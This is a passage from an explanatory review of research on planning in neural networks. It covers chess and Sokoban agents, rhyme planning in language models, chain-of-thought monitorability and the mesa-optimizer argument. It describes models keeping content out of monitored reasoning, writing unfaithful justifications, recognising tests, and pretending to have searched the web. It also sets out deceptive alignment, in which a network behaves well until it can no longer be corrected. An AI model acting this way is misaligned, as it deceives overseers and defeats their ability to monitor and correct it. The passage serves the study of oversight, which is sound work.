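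Jenner expects the outcome to depend on how broad the missing tactic is. A network would probably cope without a very narrow one. Jenner is much less sure about a broad one, such as all checkmates on the opponent's back row, but thinks the network could still succeed if choosing moves and predicting checkmate rely on mostly the same parts of it. Success would therefore not show whether the network looks ahead, because what it learned from choosing moves could help it predict checkmate without doing so. Another proposal from p.b. was to retrain Leela on help mates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. Jenner expected Leela to learn these faster than a new network would, but mostly because of patterns it had already learned.

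A clearer design would remove the tactic from both tasks. Researchers could train two networks that are identical except that one never sees a bishop block a rook's checkmate. Both would still see bishops moving, pieces blocking other checks and rooks giving checkmate. Researchers would then test whether the network that never saw this block rejects the knight move to g6 when a bishop can drop back to h6. By repeating this with narrower and broader gaps in the training data, they could measure how far the network generalises, which is the scale Jenner described. If the network rejects the move and patching shows that its choice depends on h6, it has probably connected the move to that square by working through the line.

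The gap would be hard to create. Leela learns from search results, so a position two moves before the block also carries information about it, and the researchers would have to remove those positions too. They would also need a comparison tactic of similar difficulty, since the first network might do worse only because the tactic is hard. Mészáros and colleagues ran a partial version of this test with promoted pieces, but they withheld unusual sets of pieces instead of a tactic.

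Sokoban would be an easier place to start because the agent's network is much smaller. Researchers could leave every level in which a box can block a corridor out of training, then test whether the agent avoids the trap and whether extra thinking time helps. If the agent avoided the trap only after extra time, and its plan changed during that time, stored patterns would be a very unlikely explanation.

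## Whether language models plan ahead

Today's AI agents run on language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model runs one forward pass to produce each token, adds the token to the text and uses the longer text as input for the next pass.

A language model could plan within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, by representing words or steps that lie ahead, much as Leela represents later moves. It could also plan in writing. Most current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, in a chain of thought, where they can try a step, reject it and try another. A model can do only so much computation in one pass, as Hashim explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), so it writes down an intermediate result and continues from there. A supervisor can read this written reasoning,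 but needs tools such as probes and patching to detect planning within a pass.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence of planning within a forward pass comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could produce this couplet without planning, by writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

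To find out, the researchers used a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce part of the model's computation with many simpler features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can label each one by looking at the text that activates it. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second line.

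When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the words before the rhyme changed as well. A comparison leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit". When the researchers inserted an unrelated word, such as "green", the model often ended its line with that word. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that this worked in 70% of 25 poems and that changing the same features at other tokens had no effect.

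This resembles the steering experiments in Sokoban, where editing an internal plan changed what the agent did. But Anthropic's researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always choose its rhyme in advance.

### Repeating the test on open models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, so four studies in 2026 looked for the same behaviour in models whose weights anyone can download. Maar and colleagues distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, the model represents a later word in advance, and that representation causes it to write the word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between. A model that represented a rhyme in advance and used it only when writing the last word would be planning forward but not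 backward.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a similar definition and explain why a successful probe isn't enough to show that a model plans. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the task needs no planning.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To turn a rhyme in "-ick" into one in "-ain", they added this vector to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line:

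v = 1.5 × (average activation for "-ain" lines − average activation for "-ick" lines)

The models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one, except for a few that were already poor at rhyming. To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that last word. For example, after a first line ending in "brick", one model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Even without the first line, all the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have made that rhyme more likely. Lines written under steering made the new rhyme more likely in the same way. Maar and colleagues conclude that all language models with at least a billion parameters plan implicitly.

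Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and reached a more cautious conclusion. They first tested sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" reliably, in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying the features by five made the models much better at it. This is good evidence of planning, but only one word ahead.

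In couplets, the models showed little backward planning. Steering at the end of the first line made the larger models use a new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of only about 60% for even the best of them. But the words before the rhyme didn't seem to prepare for it. A steered model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after words written without steering as after words it had written under steering. The features suggest this is because the model retrieves the sound it has to match from the end of the first line when it nears the end of the second.

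Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probing with activation patching in 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. In a successful case, the model was given the line ending in "fright" but continued "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

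In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline. But patching those activations redirected the rhyme in only one of the 14 models, Gemma-3-27B, where it succeeded 63% of the time at the best layer. The other models evidently held the information at the newline without using it. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the newline accounted for about 90% of the effect. These figures come from only five pairs of lines, so the 63% is uncertain (95% interval 48% to 78%), but the contrast with the other models is large.

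### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Where changing activations redirected the rhyme | Whether earlier words prepared for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Newline | Yes, in the examples shown |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, up to 32 billion parameters | Last word of the first line in all, newline strongly in two | Yes, more than chance |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion | End of the first line, in the larger models | Little sign of it |
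| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, up to 70 billion | Last word of the first line in most, newline in one | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Last token before the rhyme | Not tested |

Planning can look universal or rare in language models, depending largely on which token's activations researchers change. Changing early-layer activations at the last word of the first line is close to giving the model a different word to read. Any model that can rhyme would then match the new word, whether it chose the rhyme at the start of the second line or at the end by attending back to that word, so success there is weak evidence of planning. Changing activations at the newline is a better test because a newline has no sound to rhyme with, and this test gives clear evidence of planning only for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

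The disagreement about backward planning may come from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so their models could still get the rhyme from it, which would hide any effect of the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line. Their test is better for checking whether a line leads to its rhyme, but it doesn't show how early the preparation began. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme usually matter only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features in larger Qwen models that prepare short phrases such as "in the night". Many open models may plan the last few words of a line but not the whole line.

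Jacopin's results seem to contradict those of Maar and colleagues more directly. In Gemma 2 2B, six standard methods, including steering vectors and activation patching, never redirected a rhyme to the intended word. The same kind of steering worked on facts and could change "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39%. Only changing transcoder features worked on rhymes. In one poem, suppressing the features for words like "about" and adding one for "around" raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46%.

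The location of the change probably matters too. Jacopin applied these methods just before the rhyme word, while Maar and colleagues steered at the end of an earlier line. In a July 2026 revision, Jacopin limits the negative result to the six methods tested and reports that changing the newline has no effect in these models. The successful intervention therefore changes the next word, which is little evidence of planning ahead.

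Jacopin also argues that these models commit to an answer early and that no later layer corrects it. Adding a contradictory feature in Gemma's last few layers, at up to twice the original strength, did not change the chosen word. In Leela, by contrast, the last layers often overturn a move that earlier layers favoured. But Jacopin's claim is based on two small models, and both tasks (rhymes and facts) mostly require retrieval.

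### Whether a chosen word is a plan

It is uncertain whether Claude 3.5 Haiku meets all three requirements for planning used in the Sokoban work. The model clearly acts on its chosen rhyme. It is less clear whether it forms a sequence of steps, because the experiments found only a single future word and not the steps leading to it. The evidence is weakest for evaluation. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active and the model used one of them, but nobody has shown that it compared the lines they would lead to.

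The result therefore fits look-ahead, as in Leela's knight puzzle, better than planning.

Couplets are also an unusually favourable case, because the rhyme scheme determines much about a word several tokens away. When Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text, accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each word is. These models don't seem to routinely choose their exact words far in advance, though this result doesn't rule out vaguer plans, such as the topic of the next paragraph.

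### How many steps fit into one pass

Finding a route or ordering a series of actions requires more than picking a word. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps a language model can plan without writing anything down.

Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several branches of equal length leaving one starting point. Suppose the branches are S–A–B–C and S–D–E–F. The model is given the connections as a shuffled list and has to name the first step from S to F. A and D look equally good from S, so the model has to trace the route back from F to E to D. With two branches, guessing is right half the time. The researchers generously counted a branch length as solvable if a model did reliably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

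| Model | Preparation | Longest branch solved |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained only on this task | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on the task | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Models trained to write out each step | Fine-tuned on written solutions | 20, the longest tried |

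A very large increase in model size therefore let models plan only a few more steps ahead. Larger models handled many branches much better than long ones. When the models wrote out their steps, they learned to solve branches of length 20 in only 20 training updates.

The main difficulty seems to be discovering the method. Training gave no credit for a partly correct trace, and models trained directly on branches of six or more never did better than chance. But some models that had learned the method on shorter branches then solved branches of up to eight. In earlier work by other researchers, small transformers trained on easy and hard cases together reached at least 15 steps in a single pass. The small transformer's attention suggests that it learned to trace the route backwards from the target, much as the Sokoban network extends a route from a target towards a box.

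The task deliberately leaves out clues that would allow a shortcut. Real problems usually contain such clues, so a model might get further on them by recognition. Newer models may also do better than GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026.

### Written reasoning as search

A chain of thought removes the limit of a single pass because every token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. In the star graph, a model can write that F connects to E, then that E connects to D, so it only has to work out one easy step at a time. It can also write down a possible solution, find a mistake and return to an earlier step. When it compares several attempts and keeps the best, it is doing explicit search, with the alternatives and their evaluation written in the text.

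Training on successful reasoning can turn some of this search into amortized intuition. Suppose a model starts a type of problem with approach A in 70% of its attempts and approach B in 30%. A succeeds one time in ten and B one time in two, so out of 100 attempts, 7 succeed with A and 15 with B. If the developer trains the model to reproduce the successful attempts, it will start with B about 68% of the time (15 out of 22), and about 91% of the time after a second round. The model can then choose B without first trying A and failing. AlphaZero's network improves in a similar way when it learns to predict the result of its own search.

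In this example the model still writes out the rest of the solution, but a model can also be trained to answer without writing any steps. Xu and colleagues first taught their small transformer to write each step of the route, then gradually compressed the written steps until it answered directly. It then solved two-branch graphs with branches of length up to six perfectly in a single pass, twice the length it had learned from answers alone. The method did not fully scale to harder graphs, probably because the network was too small to hold the whole procedure.

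How much of this happens in the largest models is uncertain. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better performance without written reasoning to more accurate prediction of text in pretraining and to some changes in architecture. It links reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to models' greater control over what their chain of thought contains, which could help them keep things out of it. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how well a supervisor can monitor a model, but OpenAI concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor.

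### Whether the written reasoning decides the answer

Reading a model's reasoning helps a supervisor only if the model's answer depends on that reasoning. A model might settle on an answer in its first pass and then write reasons to support it. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, for instance with a misleading hint, and the models frequently wrote reasoning that justified it. Later work found the same in newer reasoning models. As in the rhyme result, but on a larger scale, a hidden choice of where to end shapes the text that comes before.

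A model's account of its own method can also be wrong. Anthropic's 2025 study traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two results. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The example shows that the model could not accurately describe its own computation. Because the explanation came after the answer, it doesn't show that a chain of thought written beforehand would have been unfaithful.

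Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. A model that fails at six steps in a single pass can't have worked out a 20-step route before it starts writing. Xu and colleagues cite research by Emmons and others, which found that models struggle to evade a monitor when a task requires them to write out their reasoning. Measuring what models can do without writing therefore gives indirect evidence of whether their written reasoning is faithful. If models become able to plan more steps without writing, their written reasoning will have to be genuine on fewer tasks.

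### What has changed since 2025

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, with co-authors from several leading AI companies, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. It is fragile because some models only tend to write out their reasoning, while others need to, and further training could easily change that tendency. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the paper asked developers to report such changes and that OpenAI's chief scientist was one of its co-authors.

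OpenAI has since reported such a change in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Its documentation, quoted in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The range of tasks the model can complete without any chain of thought is "greatly expanded". Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although the new model's reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models.

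Astra's design may be part of the reason. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, discusses reports that it uses "recurrent depth", running the same layers several times before producing a token, much as the Sokoban agent does before each move. OpenAI has not fully confirmed this, and its chief scientist replied that the company is committed to keeping chains of thought interpretable. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

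How serious such a change is depends partly on how much computation it hides. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something a person could read. For example:

- A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 60,000 layers of computation in sequence. But at most 60 of them can follow one another before the result has to pass through a written token, so the opaque depth is 60 layers.
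- If the model runs its layers twice for each token, the opaque depth doubles to 120.
- If it also passes its internal activations directly from each token to the next, the opaque depth could be as much as 120,000, because the computation no longer has to go through the text.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) treats tokens as readable if the model learned them from material people can understand, such as text or code, and its developer has not added new kinds of output or modified the model to use the existing ones as a code for something else. By this measure, the opaque serial depth of open-weight models has grown slowly, roughly in line with their number of layers. The measure is easy to apply before training, but by design, it doesn't account for ordinary later training, even if that training makes the reasoning unreadable in practice.

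Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the depth of its current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra is far from a design that reasons without text for thousands of steps. But ability can still improve greatly with a modest increase in depth. Xu and colleagues found that models could carry out longer plans than they could discover for themselves, so better training might teach a model to use more of the steps that already fit into one forward pass. Neither the depth figure nor OpenAI's description of Astra shows how well it would do on star graphs.

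The most detailed evidence comes from older or smaller models. The rhyme experiments cover Claude 3.5 Haiku and open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and they test planning for single words, not the long tasks that agents now carry out. Most of what is known about the newest agents comes from their developers' own tests. These agents plan in writing and can do more without writing than their predecessors, but how they do this within a single forward pass is unknown.

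Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on five conditions. The reasoning has to be necessary for hard tasks, readable and faithful to the actual computation. A monitor reading it has to catch harmful behaviour and do better than one that sees only the model's actions. They audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none reports on all five conditions, although at least one company has reported on each condition. The companies use different tests, so their results are hard to compare. Outsiders can't check the results without the raw reasoning, which developers have reasons to withhold, such as the risk that competitors would train models on it.

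## Whether seeing an agent's plan helps predict its actions

A supervisor who could foresee an agent's next few actions could stop a harmful one in time, for example when a self-driving car is about to run a red light. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested how much it helps to see what the agent computes before it acts. They compared agents that plan in different ways and also tried predicting actions by running a copy of the agent in a simulation.

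### Four agents and two predictions

The researchers used four agents that play Sokoban. Two, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly. Each has a world model, a network that has learned to predict the results of actions, and tries out sequences of moves in it before acting. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, chooses the sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, while Thinker learned its own way of searching. DRC has no world model but plans implicitly, as the probing and steering experiments showed. IMPALA has no world model and doesn't behave like a planner, so the researchers treated it as a non-planning agent.

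They then trained another network, the predictor, to answer two questions about each agent:

- Which five actions will the agent take after the current one? An answer counted as correct only if all five actions were right.
- Will the agent step on a marked blue square within the next five steps? The researchers scored the answers with F1, the same measure as in the probing studies.

If S_t is the current board and A_t the current action, the two tasks are to estimate

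P(A_{t+1}, A_{t+2}, …, A_{t+5} | S_t, A_t)

P(the agent steps on the marked square at least once from t+1 to t+5 | S_t, A_t)

The basic predictor received only the board and the current action. Another predictor also received the agent's inner state, meaning some of the computation behind its choice of action.

| Agent | Inner state given to the predictor | Help with the next five actions | Help with the marked square |
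|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The line its search visited most | Large (40% to 87% correct) | Large |
| Thinker | All the lines it tried | Large | Large |
| DRC | The raw numbers in its memory | Moderate | None |
| IMPALA | The raw numbers in its last convolutional layer | Moderate | None |

The gain for IMPALA may be smaller than it appears in the table. Chung and colleagues call it moderate in their paper but minimal in their conference slides.

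The figures for MuZero count a prediction as correct only if all five actions are right, so the predictor's accuracy on each action was higher. If errors were independent and every action had the same chance p of being predicted correctly, the chance of getting all five right would be p to the power 5. An accuracy of 40% without the plan would then mean p is about 83%, and 87% with it would mean p is about 97%. The predictor would mispredict about one action in six without the plan and one in 36 with it. In practice, errors probably cluster, because an agent that takes an unexpected turn will also be somewhere unexpected for the next few steps, so the true accuracy per action would be somewhat lower than these estimates.

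### The marked square

Chung and colleagues suggest that inner states didn't help predict whether DRC and IMPALA would cross the marked square because the square had no effect on reward, so the agents had no reason to represent it. The square doesn't affect reward for MuZero and Thinker either, but their plans include their predicted positions, so a predictor can check whether the planned route crosses it.

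This matters for supervision because the agent may have learned to ignore the events a supervisor worries about. For example, a delivery robot trained only on speed might have no internal signal that it is entering a private garden.

However, the explanation seems incomplete for DRC. Bush and colleagues could read from DRC's memory which squares it would step on again. The predictor was also given the board, so in principle it could have found the marked square and looked up DRC's plan for it, even if DRC didn't represent the mark. The predictor may have failed to learn this look-up from the raw numbers, or the plan may not have shown whether DRC would reach the square within five steps.

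### Running the agent in a simulation

The researchers also tried simulation, which doesn't require a readable plan. They trained a world model of Sokoban, ran DRC or IMPALA inside it and gave the resulting play sequences to the predictor. If the world model matched the game exactly, repeated runs would show the true probability of each future. In their slides, they compare reading inner states to observing an animal's brain activity, and simulation to putting the animal in an artificial world and watching what it does.

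With simulation, predictions for DRC and IMPALA became even more accurate than the plan-based predictions for MuZero and Thinker. A supervisor can therefore still predict an agent that has no explicit plan, if they can run a copy of it in a good simulation.

Sokoban is a favourable case, though, because it has a small board and fixed rules. Chung and colleagues tested less accurate simulations by using a smaller world model, a version of the game with random events, and a version with part of its state hidden. For predicting actions, reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker generally held up better than simulating the other agents. The results for the marked square were more mixed.

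A bad world model hurts predictions made by simulating DRC and IMPALA more than predictions made from the plans of MuZero and Thinker, even though these explicit planners also use a world model. Chung and colleagues think this is because explicit planners learn to act with their imperfect models and can adapt to the errors, which their plans then reflect. DRC and IMPALA trained in the real game, so a flawed simulation may put them in situations they never learned to handle.

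Errors also build up with each simulated step. If a simulation gets each step right 99% of the time, it has about a 95% chance of getting five steps in a row right, but only a 61% chance of getting 50 right. Not every error changes what the agent does, but a supervisor who wants warning far in advance needs a much more accurate simulation than one who only needs to know the next action.

### Choosing a method

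Reading an agent's plan works well when the agent already produces one in a usable form, especially if its surroundings are hard to simulate. The supervisor also doesn't have to run the agent again. Simulation is better suited to an agent that has no readable plan but operates in a setting with well-known rules, such as a warehouse robot with a detailed model of its building. It works less well when the outcome depends on other people or on information the simulation lacks. It also has to finish before the real agent acts.

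With either method, a supervisor has to consider false alarms, which Chung and colleagues also warn about. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one of every 1,000 five-step stretches, and a predictor catches 95% of these cases but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Over 100,000 stretches, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful cases and raise 1,998 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 22 would be real. Stopping the agent at every alarm might be acceptable for a slow robot, but a car that brakes for no reason can cause an accident.

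### Plans that change

A visible plan helps predict an agent's actions only while the agent follows it. MuZero searches again before every move, so it can drop the rest of a plan after taking the first step. It can't have done this very often in this experiment, because the predictor got all five actions right 87% of the time. But if the predictor kept its 97% accuracy per action for 20 actions, it would get the whole sequence right only about 57% of the time, which is still far better than about 3% without the plan.

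Replanning is probably more common when an agent's surroundings keep changing. The agent may abandon its plan because something unexpected happened, which is when a supervisor most needs a warning. In other systems, later processing can override a plan, as in Leela's forgotten puzzles.

Chung and colleagues also made MuZero's plans easier to use than usual. They used a world model trained to predict the whole screen, so a plan came with pictures of the expected positions. MuZero's usual model predicts only what matters for the task, such as future rewards. With that model, an observer would still see the intended moves but would have to work out separately what they lead to.

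### Whether the comparison was fair to DRC

In the comparison, the predictor received MuZero's plan as a sequence of moves, which is almost the same as the actions it had to predict. For DRC, it received thousands of unlabelled numbers and had to learn which ones contained the plan. The difference in accuracy therefore reflects how easy each plan was to read as well as how much the agent had planned.

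Another experiment by Bush and colleagues suggests why DRC's memory is hard to use in this way. They trained probes on the agent's whole memory in a layer to predict its action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes that saw just the board. DRC stores its plan by location, not by time. Its memory might contain "move left from this square" and "push this box down from there", but not which comes first. If the agent plans routes for several boxes, an observer can't read directly from its memory which route it will take next.

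Later work makes it easier to recover the order of planned moves. The path channels that Taufeeque and colleagues found include short-term ones, which are good at predicting moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term ones, which are good at predicting moves beyond that. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later push until the first box has passed. A predictor that received only the short-term channels would have far fewer irrelevant numbers to sort through and would predict the next moves better.

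Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 comparison with these channels, but two studies from autumn 2026 come close. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied Bush and colleagues' probes to other recurrent Sokoban networks to study how their plans develop. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms plans, without telling them what Bush and colleagues had found. On average, the AI researchers rediscovered 8.33 of the original study's 11 main findings. They did best on the probing results and less well at using the plans to change the agent's behaviour. This suggests that AI could help find a readable plan in a new agent, but neither study measured how well such a plan predicts the next five actions compared with MuZero's.

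A fair repeat would train predictors for DRC on the raw memory and on the path channels, with the same number of examples for each. If the channels brought accuracy close to the figure for MuZero, the original gap would mostly be due to the raw memory being hard to read. Checking IMPALA for a hidden plan would also be worthwhile, because a probe could read future box pushes from Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet, which, like IMPALA, has no memory between moves.

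### Reading the next moves of a language model

The closest test with a language model gives much weaker predictions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to a goal one move at a time, with the whole grid given as text. They trained a small network to predict the model's upcoming moves from its activations at three tokens, either just before it began its written reasoning or just after it finished.

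Activations from after the reasoning predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 41.5% for activations from before it. The earlier activations were better for predicting sequences of five or more moves, but they gave all five moves correctly only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, and 7.3% equals about 59% accuracy per move if errors are independent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the broader route to the next step. A supervisor might therefore need to use activations from after the reasoning to predict the next move and activations from before it to predict longer sequences.

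Random guessing is a weak comparison, however. The model's moves were optimal 79% to 97% of the time, depending on the size of the grid, so a simple route-finding program might predict them better than the activations do. To show that inner states help, a study needs to compare against a predictor that sees the situation but nothing inside the agent, like Chung and colleagues' basic predictor. When a language model writes out its reasoning, the text may also show its plan directly, as long as the model follows what it wrote.

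Broad outcomes might be easier to predict than exact moves. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that, for an agent trained to forage without a world model, future position can be predicted from the agent's memory better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. This could partly be because an agent can't travel far in a short time, but a rough location could be enough for a supervisor who only wants to keep the agent out of a certain area.

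### When there is no plan to read

Some agents give a supervisor no plan to inspect. Yau, Russell and Hadfield, in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that once a standard reinforcement-learning agent has been trained, no general method can recover the outcome it intends. Such an agent may store only a value for each action, and a value adds up rewards across many possible futures, so quite different futures can have the same value. They solve this by collecting the missing information during training. The proof concerns agents in general, so a particular agent can still learn a representation of its route, as DRC did.

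Without a plan, a supervisor can still use the agent's past behaviour in similar situations. Chung and colleagues' basic predictor did this, and its 40% for MuZero shows that past behaviour can be useful even when the agent plans. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes a method that represents an agent's habits as a computer program. After watching a scripted agent for 20 steps, the method predicted the agent's next ten actions in a different environment, less accurately than in the original environment but better than the alternatives tested.

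Past behaviour can also reveal habits that you would not predict from the agent's goal. When Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key on one of two equally short routes, their language model picked it up 67.3% of the time. Someone predicting from the goal alone would have had no reason to expect the model to favour that route.

Simulation is another way to predict behaviour, and OpenAI has tried a version of it for language models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had an unreleased model write the next response. They counted each kind of misbehaviour in the responses to forecast how common it would be after release. Because this method predicts rates rather than what the model will do in a particular conversation, it can help a company decide whether to release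 a model, but it can't help a supervisor decide when to step in.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts on the same categories. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and it beat that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories. Where behaviour had changed substantially, it did so in 8 of 11 categories. Past behaviour is thus a good guide until the agent changes, which is when simulation is most useful.

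As in Sokoban, the biggest errors came from a simulation that didn't match the real environment. The largest was in forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the simulation had matched perfectly, their forecasts would have been off by at most a factor of about 2.5.

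A language model might also behave differently if it recognises a test. When another copy of the model judged transcripts, it identified almost all of the traditional tests as tests, but flagged only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. Coding agents are harder to simulate because they run programs and change files. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the responses of these tools. When the second model had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool use, its simulated sessions fooled a judging model 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell simulated sessions from real ones. Without this access, the figure was 11.6%.

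This approach can still miss rare failures. If a disastrous failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing an example.

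## Whether inner search makes an agent more dangerous

Inner search may help oversight by giving the supervisor a plan to read, but AI safety researchers have often treated it as a warning sign. A system that searches needs some standard for choosing between options, and training might give it the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues set out this worry in the 2019 paper that introduced mesa-optimizers.

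### From search to a wrong goal

In that paper, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective, and if it represents that objective explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it computes nothing, so it isn't an optimizer. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that meets the definition, and its mesa-objective is the standard that guides its search. The argument has five steps:

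1. Training on a varied task produces a network that searches.
2. The search needs a standard for choosing, and no programmer writes it. The network ends up with whatever standard gave good results in training.
3. Several standards can give equally good results. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. Looking for doors and looking for red things then produce the same behaviour.
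4. The standards come apart in new situations. If the doors are blue and other objects are red, an agent that looks for red things will walk past the doors.
5. Because the agent works out its actions afresh, it is still good at getting what it looks for. It finds the red objects efficiently, even in mazes unlike any it trained on.

The fifth step separates this failure from ordinary incompetence, in which an agent placed in a new maze bumps into walls. Here the agent copes well with the new maze and can use its abilities to reach outcomes nobody wanted.

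On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave two reasons to expect training to produce search: it is relatively simple, and it generalises well. Hubinger also argued that behaviour in training can't reveal whether a network searches, because a network that searches and a collection of heuristics can behave identically in training and then differ in new situations. In the worst case, called deceptive alignment, a network with the wrong goal recognises that it is in training and behaves as its developers want until they can no longer correct it. Deceptive alignment takes much more than search, since the network also has to understand its own situation and plan beyond the end of training.

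The argument assumes that the network has one objective that stays the same across situations, and that its abilities carry over to new situations better than its goal does. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they also assume search is enough to produce a coherent objective. They consider this reasonable, but write that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Critics have attacked both parts.

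### Heuristics with a goal and search without one

*Malign generalization without internal search*, a forum post, argues that an agent can be dangerous without inner search. For example, an agent might land a spacecraft by switching between rules for different situations. If the landing pad was always red in training, the rules for firing the thrusters might depend on where the red ground is. The agent could then land skilfully on the wrong patch of red ground without comparing plans.

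A defender of the 2019 argument could answer that such rules work only in situations similar to the ones they came from, so an agent that relies on them should be less capable in unfamiliar situations than one that searches. This is plausible, but a large enough set of rules could still cover many situations in which a wrong goal does damage.

Search may not be sufficient either. *Searching for Searching for Search* points out that a network can search over actions, over outcomes from which it works backwards, or over intermediate points such as the chokepoints of a maze. It might also rank its options without scoring them. In *Searching for Search*, a post written at Conjecture, NicholasKees and janus (2022) give the example of a chess player who searches for threats, because every successful plan has to deal with them, without considering any complete plan. A supervisor who found this process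 inside a network would learn what counts as a threat, but not what the network is ultimately trying to achieve.

The same post gives a good reason to expect an explicit objective in more capable systems. A search that works on many problems can't have one target built into every step, so it has to receive the target as an input. People can plan a trip to almost any distant city with the same few steps, such as booking a flight and getting to the airport. An agent with a general search would store its target separately from the search procedure, and a supervisor might be able to read or replace it. The 2019 argument therefore applies best to agents with broad abilities, so a network that only plays chess is a poor test of it.

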